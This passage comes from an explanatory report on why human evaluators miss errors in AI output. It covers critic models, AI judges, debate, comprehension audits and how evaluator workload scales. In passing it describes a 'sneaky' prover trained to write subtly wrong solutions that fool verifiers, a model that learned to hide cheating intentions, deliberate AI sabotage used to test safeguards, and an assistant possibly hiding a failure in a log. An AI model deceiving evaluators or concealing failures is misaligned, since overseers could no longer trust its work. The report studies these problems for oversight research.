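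AI systems can also remove the signs that usually make a reader suspicious. People who don't understand a subject often write hesitantly or contradict themselves. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers reduce the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check. Spending more time doesn't always help either. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still accepted more wrong ones.

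### Kruger and Dunning, and their critics

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is the best-known statement of this idea. In four studies, Kruger and Dunning tested people on humour, grammar or logic and asked them how they thought they had done. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter had beaten about 12% of the participants but thought they had beaten about 62%. Kruger and Dunning called this a dual burden, because people who lack a skill make mistakes and also lack the means to recognise them. In one study, students who were weak in grammar also graded other people's grammar less accurately, which is close to what an evaluator does.

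Part of this pattern would appear even if weak performers had no special lack of insight. The 12th percentile is not a finding, because the bottom quarter of any group averages about 12.5. Now suppose that everybody guesses their own rank by the same rule, with some random error:

guess = 66 + 0.1 × (actual percentile − 50)

Under the rule, people in the bottom quarter place themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high, and people in the top quarter place themselves at the 70th, about 18 points too low. This happens even though the rule gives everyone the same poor insight. It assumes only that people think they are somewhat above average and have a vague idea of their rank. Luck adds to the effect, because some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day, and their guesses may fit their usual ability better than their scores do. Wikipedia's article *Dunning–Kruger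 effect* cites mathematical analyses and comparisons between cultures that challenge either the effect or the original explanation.

The arithmetic doesn't explain all of the evidence. When Kruger and Dunning improved participants' skills, the participants became better at recognising their limits, which the rule above doesn't predict. Other studies found that students who do badly in an exam are also worse at telling which of their own answers are right. These studies looked at single answers, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about rank.

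The critics' reading is no more reassuring for anyone who relies on evaluators. Under the rule above, a person's guess rises by only one point when their true rank rises by ten. An evaluator's opinion of her own ability would then be nearly useless as a guide to it, whether she was good or bad, so a company couldn't find good evaluators by asking applicants how good they were.

### Searching for a contradiction and finding none

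Recchia and colleagues, whose reanalysis suggested that people often defer to the model when they don't know an answer, also ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people using it were right only 69%. Another group also read arguments that the model had written for each of the two answers, in a single-turn debate. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

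The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, were told that the model was right most of the time but not always, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received six research suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

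GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, and the difference was not significant. Each person spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers unread. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right.

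The participants' explanations help show why. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One who had researched a medical question wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that the answer is right, so a rise in confidence wasn't always a mistake. How far it should rise depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose that a search exposes a wrong answer with probability d and never casts doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, the chance that its answer is right after a clean search is

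0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure that an answer is correct, then searches it for errors and finds none. A surgeon who would find 90% of the errors can now be 97% sure, while a novice who would find 10% of them should be only 77% sure. But the novice doesn't know what share of errors she would find, because estimating it requires knowing what evidence of an error would look like and where to find it.

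The research suggestions did little to make up for this. For each question that GPT-4 had got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, the expert picked 39% of them, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. In the first wave, participants with the suggestions did significantly worse than those without, but the second wave showed no difference. Recchia and colleagues think that some people followed the suggestions mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

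Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The experiment can't fully separate this bias from an inability to find the relevant evidence, since either would leave a person with only evidence that supports the model's answer. The participants were laypeople using simple oversight methods and a model from 2023, and the researchers say the bias may be weaker with expert judges or stronger methods.

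### How well people judge their own work with AI

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects and could use AI on a random selection of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, an overestimate of 40 percentage points on average. METR (2025) regarded their poor estimates as a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

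The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). Another 47 developers took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the work on which AI helps most.

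*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated that AI sped developers up by 12% on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developers could partly tell where AI would help, but they overestimated how much.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by only two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

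A developer can time a task she does with AI, but she never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, just as an engineer who rejects a change never sees how it would have worked.

Help from AI can raise people's scores on reasoning tests and also inflate their self-assessment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants, that used questions from the American law school admission test. People working with a language model scored about three points higher but overestimated their scores by about four points. Koch concludes from these and other studies that AI seems to weaken the link between skill and self-assessment, rather than simply strengthening the Dunning–Kruger pattern, so skilled users may misjudge themselves as well.

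Overconfidence is not universal, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and each prediction could be off by at most six points in either direction. All five groups underestimated themselves, by 0.93 points on average without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Participants' confidence also helped distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time without AI and 70% with it, where 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative. Whether people working with AI overestimate themselves seems to depend on the task and on what they are asked to predict.

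### Experts who approved wrong answers

Specialists can be unaware of their errors too. One group published a benchmark of 50 questions on condensed matter theory as sound, and other physicists later repaired 29 of them.

Two better-known benchmarks had the same problem. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote and reviewed. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that software developers had screened for fairness, each with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

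That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The true share may be higher, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. It would be wrong to apply the 59.4% rate to the other tasks, since faulty tests are one of the main reasons capable models fail.

The reviewers had not marked these problems as doubtful, or somebody would have fixed them before publication. An expert can approve a wrong answer key with as much confidence as a right one.

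### Whether a judge can find its own blind spots

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that the problem is logical at its core. One example is a judge that marks worked solutions to a problem whose answer is a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The judge's rubric covers only the final digit, so the judge sorts the 20 kinds into ten groups of two and cannot distinguish a valid solution ending in 7 from a flawed one ending in 7. Mahran calls such a grouping a partition.

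Mahran assumes that everything a judge does depends only on what it perceives. The judge must then respond identically to the two solutions ending in 7, even when asked about its own limits, so its report about itself can't indicate that they differ. Only a judge that can tell them apart could reveal this blind spot, and that judge has its own partition, with blind spots that someone else would have to find. He concludes that nobody in this chain can certify that their own judgement is adequate.

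The step about self-reports follows from the assumption, but a report that is the same for both solutions can still be true. The judge could say of every solution, "I don't check the reasoning", and be right each time. The engineer could likewise say that she can't judge rules about antibiotics, whichever version of the line she is reading. Mahran's result rules out an evaluator noticing that the two solutions differ when seeing them one at a time, but the evaluator could still know in general what kinds of things they can't judge.

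Mahran notes that the result covers only solutions the judge sees separately. A judge who sees two solutions side by side has a new input, and she may spot a difference she would otherwise have missed. His model also leaves out memory and assumes that a judge always responds to the same input in the same way. Real evaluators remember what happened to earlier patients, and they sometimes reach different verdicts on the same output on different days, which is a sign that the output is hard for them to judge.

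The chain of ever better judges is less of an obstacle in practice, because a second judge can be useful without being better overall. Suppose another judge reads only the reasoning, not the final digit. Alone, it can't tell a solution ending in 3 from one ending in 7, but the two judges together can tell all 20 kinds apart. An engineer and a pharmacologist help each other in the same way. But they can share blind spots, so the regress still rules out a final guarantee.

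The argument doesn't fit the engineer's mistake about the antibiotic very well. She can easily see that a line using full body weight differs from one using part of it, but she doesn't know which is right. Mahran says that telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for competence. His argument fits the installation log better, because the log looked the same whether the assistant had hidden a failure or sensibly stopped.

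### Measuring what evaluators miss

If evaluators can't tell how well they judge, somebody has to test them with outputs whose quality is already known. For example, suppose the hospital plants 20 errors in the changes that the engineer reviews, and she catches 12. Her estimated detection rate is 60%. If she also found nine real errors in the same changes, there were probably about 15, so about six remain.

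With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, because a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81% would fit the result. A larger problem is that the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. An engineer who plants errors for a colleague won't think of the antibiotic rule, so the hospital needs a pharmacologist to plant some as well. Training on evaluators' approval also removes the errors they notice, so they will probably catch planted errors more often than real ones, and the test will overstate their ability.

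Organisations can also test their oversight by planting misbehaviour. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage the organisation's research and checks whether the usual safeguards catch the sabotage. They point out that, as proposed, this mainly tests automated safeguards rather than what the people involved understand.

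A calibration test asks evaluators to attach a probability to each verdict and compares the probabilities with how often the verdicts are right. If the engineer is right on 70 of the 100 verdicts that she called 90% certain, the hospital can treat her later 90% ratings as 70%. But good calibration alone doesn't make her verdicts useful. Someone who gave a 75% probability to every GPT-4 answer in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any wrong answer from a right one. The test should therefore also measure whether she is more confident when she is right, as *Designing Against Deskilling* did. The results apply only to the kind of work tested, because an engineer who is well calibrated about code may not be about drug doses.

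Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, with what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors at an AI company would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for up to about 90 minutes. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Together they would have to show a thorough understanding of the work's design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't yet do that.

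Auditors would grade each piece of work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would pause releases that depend on the work until the staff had closed the gap. Staff would need to have understood the work when they approved it, so learning it the night before the audit would not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining individuals, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they don't know. They also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did.

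Such an audit could give the engineer the warning she lacked. If an auditor asked her why the dose depends on full body weight, she would probably notice that she had no answer. But somebody has to think of the question, and an auditor who knew no pharmacology might accept her fluent account of the code. The audits test whether people understand what they approved, not whether it is right, and someone can explain a mistaken design in full detail.

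Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten pieces of work would fail. Two auditors would spend about 1,000 hours in total over about three months, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours. The auditors would grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

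High agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but two auditors can also agree because they overlook the same gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no problems, it couldn't show whether staff understand their work or the audits don't detect ignorance. Auditors could reduce this doubt by testing their own method with planted errors. They could question a few volunteers about work the volunteers had never seen, without being told who the volunteers are, and then check that the volunteers failed.

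## How a remedy for one weakness can worsen another

Once a test has shown that the hospital's engineer misses errors, the hospital will want to help her. But most kinds of help reduce one cause of wrong verdicts and worsen another.

| Remedy | Relieves | Can aggravate |
|---|---|---|
| More time for each output | Too little time | Too much to read, because she opens fewer outputs |
| Critic model (an AI system that points out flaws) | Too little time; missing subject knowledge | Too much to read, because of false alarms |
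| Training systems to write checkable solutions | Reasoning too long to follow | None of the five directly, but more outputs are wrong |
| AI judge | Too much to read | Missing subject knowledge, where the judge has the same gaps as the system |
| Decomposition | Reasoning too long to follow | Reasoning that connects the parts, which nobody checks |
| Debate | Missing subject knowledge | Too much to read; trust in the more persuasive side |
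| Showing her an AI system's verdict | Too little time; missing subject knowledge | Missing subject knowledge, because she uses less of her own |
| Process-based feedback | Late or invisible effects | Missing subject knowledge, because she must know which steps work |
| Summaries | Too much to read | Facts out of sight, because summaries omit details |

### Critic models and false alarms

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to comment on code. Contractors planted and documented subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, checking that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the code for about 50 minutes per piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring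 errors, raters preferred its reviews to the human ones 63% of the time.

The human reviewers wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software library the code used, so the critic compensated for missing knowledge as well as missing effort. But it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Reviews with more comments caught more real bugs and reported more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer false claims, though still more than reviews by people working alone.

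The engineer has to check each false alarm before she can dismiss it. CriticGPT's standard reviews commented on about four passages. At three minutes per comment, checking them takes 12 minutes, but she can judge a one-page change by herself in ten. So the critic saves her time only if she reads the comments instead of the code, in which case she misses whatever it missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that an evaluator had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of these answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. In about three quarters of the flagged answers, contractors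 found no serious problem.

False alarms are rarer in some later systems, such as Yang and colleagues' detector for coding agents' reports, though it had a list of the kinds of false claim to look for. Elasky and colleagues argued from their experiments with AI judges that evaluators have to keep checking even a more accurate critic's claims. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and didn't study bugs spread over many lines, so their results are weak evidence about errors like the one in the engineer's dose, which arises from a dozen interacting steps.

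### Solutions that are easier to check but less often right

Reasoning is easier to follow if the system has learned to write for a reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

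The researchers then trained two models against each other. A prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier learned to predict whether they were correct. The prover's instructions told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". If v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role, the reward was

- v for a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role, when v is positive
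- −v for a wrong solution in the helpful role or a correct one in the sneaky role, when v is positive
- −1 whenever v is zero or negative

The helpful prover therefore received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did. In each round, the verifier trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones that had fooled previous versions of it.

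After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Whether a more readable system is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many wrong answers evaluators end up accepting. Suppose a hard-to-read system is right 90% of the time and evaluators accept 60% of its wrong answers, so they accept a wrong answer in 6% of cases. With a readable system that is right only 80% of the time, they accept a wrong answer in 4% of cases if they accept just 20% of its wrong answers. But if the hard-to-read system were right 95% of the time and evaluators still accepted 60% of its wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer in only 3% of cases.

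The sneaky prover also improved, producing wrong solutions with fewer and subtler flaws. Contractors caught these solutions less often, though this result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues think may be flawed. A developer would have to keep such a model away from users, but could use it to plant realistic errors when testing evaluators.

The training worked when the verifier was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used to train each. It failed when the verifier was much smaller than that or as large as the prover. The method also needs problems whose answers the developer already knows, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it on only one set of easy problems. They did not test whether a model trained this way would write readable solutions in fields where nobody has an answer key.

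They suggest avoiding the tax by letting one model work without having to make its reasoning readable, and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. Another reason to leave the first model's reasoning alone is that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' training taught a cheating model to hide its intentions. Formal proofs in Lean allow a similar division of labour, because the checking program needs only the finished proof.

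### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge can read everything, but it may share the blind spots of the system it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be right or both wrong on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

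of questions. A measure of similarity should count only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are right or wrong together on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the probability each model gave each answer option and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

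The study tested nine judges on 39 models with 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate the model was and how closely its mistakes matched the judge's. The judge then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Adjusting for the models' accuracy lowered the correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

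Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, developers will rely most on AI judges when those judges are least independent of the systems they judge. But the study is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

People may still be useful because they make different mistakes from AI models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about detecting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. On questions set aside for testing, the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, while those of people and a model correlated at 0.41. The majority answer from people was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet's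 answer was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who could always pick the right answer when the two differed would be right 78.0% of the time.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose which source to use for each question. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source, and the best rule for each did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source throughout. They chose questions on which models scored below 70%, so people would probably add less on easier questions.

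### Ten findings that rest on one assumption

When a judgement is split into parts, people can follow each part and still overlook what the parts have in common. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how such systems behave.

Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes a third of the time. Beforehand, the evaluators think the system is as likely to be scheming as not. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with a probability of

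(1/3)^10 ≈ 1 in 59,000

so after ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming is about 0.002%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. It then passes all ten with a probability of about 10%, and the chance that the system is scheming is

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

This is over 5,000 times the first estimate. Ten evaluators could each read one paper, correctly find no mistake in it and never discuss the theory. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely lower the 9% risk, but one equally good test that didn't depend on the theory would lower it to about 3%.

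Debate doesn't solve this problem, because it narrows a dispute to a single faulty step and here no step needs to be faulty. Bowkis and colleagues point to a method from safety engineering that maps how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, but a map can't include a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the dependencies, but the evaluators would then have to trust whoever selected the papers. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that one agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and that another try to predict the original conclusions from them. The accuracy of those predictions would show how much of the original research the new studies had captured.

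Decomposition can also leave out the original question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. On a small set of questions where the model had little confidence in its answers, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long stories, but fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond and didn't change on three tests of spotting deception. In the deception tests, the model might split a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening advice. None of them involved judging whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never considered it.

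### What persuasion does to a debate

Debate gives a judge facts she lacks, but it rewards the debater who convinces her, whether or not that debater is right. Several studies suggest that debate can still help judges. Carro and colleagues' participants, for example, became more accurate after hearing a debate. According to Kirchner and colleagues' summary of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, training debaters only to be persuasive made them more useful to both human and AI judges. The debaters in that study relied mainly on verified quotations, which made lying harder than in most debates. But Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't help judges who were short of time.

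AI systems may become so persuasive that judges can no longer resist a false argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issue, researched it in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems kept their advantage after the experts practised against the system that had beaten them. They seem to have won mainly by producing more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

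But these experiments compared how persuasive AI systems and people are, and didn't have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge trying to find the right answer. In a debate, both sides would have the AI system's skill, so the outcome depends on whether that skill helps a false argument more than a true one. By the reward model's formula, an honest debater whose case is one point stronger wins about 73% of the time. That rate stays the same if training adds three points to both sides, but falls to 38% if it adds three to the honest side and four and a half to the dishonest one. The experiments measured the total gain in persuasiveness, not whether false arguments gained more than true ones.

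If AI systems persuade by sheer quantity, a judge of a debate between two of them has much more to read and can more easily miss an unanswered falsehood. A word limit is a practical precaution. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, which removes much of the advantage of quantity but leaves less room to explain a difficult point.

### Which help improved fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared different ways of presenting the same AI assistance. They asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the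 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the people were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker gave 89.3% accuracy overall. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for doing well on these same sentences.

They then gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table covers the 280 sentences and compares individual raters with a group that had no help. The group without help was right on 71.3% of the sentences where the fact-checker was right and 61.5% of those where it was wrong.

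| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, reasoning and evidence | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate | No clear change | No clear change |

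Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning gained the most when it was right but over-relied on it when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than people without help. Quotations, which gave raters the facts but left the conclusion to them, were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters shown two opposing cases didn't over-rely on either, but they didn't learn much from them and may have ignored both.

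When people with search results and quotations rated the 280 sentences, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full reasoning with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

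Shi and colleagues found similar over-reliance when people answered their safety questions. In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short rationale. To encourage people to think for themselves, the researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, but accuracy on questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A form of decomposition with Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, yet accuracy on questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these drops.

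Xu and colleagues found no such harm when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. People scored 17.4 points higher when the model was right, and the difference when it was wrong was small and not significant. But their sample was much smaller and included only questions on which the model was unsure, where people had little to lose by following it.

### Finding the weakness before choosing the remedy

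The hospital should find out why its engineer approves bad changes before it buys a tool to help her. To run the counterfactual test, it could plant errors in some changes and show the ones she misjudges to similar engineers, giving each engineer a different kind of help or two kinds at once. If most verdicts improve with a pharmacologist's help, the engineer lacks knowledge of pharmacology, and a more readable explanation of the code won't help much.

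The hospital then has to test the remedy on errors it wasn't meant to fix. Suppose the hospital plants 60 errors, 20 of each kind, and tries a critic model.

| Errors caught out of 20 | Engineer alone | Engineer with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparisons | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong drug rules | 2 | 10 |
| Faults spread over many steps | 6 | 1 |
| Total out of 60 | 16 | 27 |

Suppose a hospital gives the engineer who checks its dosing program an AI critic that flags suspect lines. The total number of faults found rises, but the engineer now reads mainly the flagged lines and almost never finds a fault spread over many steps. The hospital could keep the critic and add a tool that traces one patient's dose through the whole program. If it had recorded only the total, it would have had no reason to add the tool, because the total had improved.

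It should also score the engineer separately on changes the critic judges correctly and on those it misjudges, as Shi and colleagues did with their models. Otherwise, the gains from following a good critic can hide that she corrects fewer mistakes herself. It should repeat the test after a few months, because help that is useful to a newcomer may not help her once she has had practice.

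## Which limit is reached first as AI systems improve

The hospital can test which weakness causes most of its engineer's mistakes today, but the answer may be different next year. The binding limit at any moment is the one whose removal would most improve evaluators' judgement. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Others expect a shortage of experts. Where nobody can safely wait for the results of the work, missing feedback may be the binding limit from the start.

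A small calculation puts these answers on one scale. Suppose evaluators have time to examine a share c of the outputs, know and understand enough to judge a share k, and can see enough of the effects to judge a share f. If the three are independent of one another, evaluators can reach a sound verdict on a share

c × k × f

of the outputs. With c = 0.25, k = 0.8 and f = 0.5, that is 10%. Time to read everything would raise it to 40%, full information about effects to 20%, and perfect expertise only to 12.5%. The smallest share is the binding limit, because raising it to 1 multiplies the total most. In practice the shares aren't independent, since an output that is hard to understand also takes longer to read, but the calculation shows what each side of the dispute has to prove.

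### The case for volume

To show how much work AI systems already do, Bodkin and colleagues cite AI's share of new code and Anthropic's report that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. That person can approve the work without understanding it. In the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

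These figures and the thinner review comments in the same projects suggest that c is falling. They don't show that k is still high, because Bodkin and colleagues didn't test how often experts failed to understand what they read. The claim that volume becomes a limit "long before" incomprehension does is therefore a judgement, though a plausible one for code.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader claim. They call human verification capacity the binding constraint on economic growth, because the cost of producing work with AI falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on people. They write the cost of checking a task as

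cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the evaluator's wage, t is the time until the task's true result shows, and S is her experience. Suppose t is two hours. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and has an experience of 1 costs $120 per check. One with four times the experience who earns $180 costs $90, but if experts become so scarce that she can charge $300, she costs $150. People can afford to check a task only if this cost is below some budget.

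The formula explains why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. But it combines several of the limits in this dispute, since experience relates to expertise and t to feedback. The number of outputs enters the model separately, through a fixed budget of human time. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a manager who can judge one agent's work but not that of a hundred agents running at once. Their argument supports the view that checking will be scarcer than producing, but doesn't establish which part of checking will fail first. The model is also theoretical, so it can't be used to estimate how large the costs of checking are.

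In their model, when checking becomes too expensive, companies use unchecked work because it is profitable, and the harm falls partly on others. This matters for interpreting METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the newsletter writer thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

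Human review could already be a limit despite this, because review slows a company only if the company waits for it. A laboratory that approves more changes without reading them will speed up, but its verdicts will get worse. A better test would give some reviewers half as many changes in the same number of hours. If they caught no larger a share of the serious faults than their colleagues did, volume would not be the binding limit for that work.

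### How long one engineer can keep up

Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week for review. Her AI agents finish two large tasks a week, and each takes her four hours to check, so she starts with eight hours of reviewing. If the number of tasks doubles every six months and nothing else changes, after t months she needs

8 × 2^(t/6)

hours a week. This reaches 30 when t = 6 × log₂(30/8), or about 11.4 months. After two years she would need 128 hours, so she could check only 23% of the work.

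If a better tool halves the time per review to two hours, she reaches her limit after 17.4 months, six months later than without it. Hiring a second engineer would delay the limit by the same amount. When work doubles at regular intervals, doubling capacity once delays the limit by one interval, so a remedy lasts only if it keeps improving or removes the need to read each output.

The result depends heavily on the assumed six-month doubling. The 183% increase over 27 months in the public AI projects is a doubling about every 18 months, which would give the engineer nearly three years. The company that He and colleagues studied reached 3.1 times its early-2025 volume by April 2026, a doubling roughly every nine months, which would give her nearly a year and a half.

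Reviews could also start to take longer than the assumed four hours. If tasks double in length every four months and review time grows in proportion, her total review hours double every 2.4 months and she runs out of time in less than five months. Review time probably grows more slowly than that, because a test can sometimes show whether a long task succeeded.

One option is to stop reviewing individual changes. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, proposes that people instead approve the decisions and contracts that software checks each change against. These are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. The hospital's staff might approve a page of dosing rules once and let automatic checks apply it to every change the agent writes. If this worked, c would hardly depend on volume. But somebody would have to know enough pharmacology to get the rules right,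 so expertise would probably become the binding limit.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

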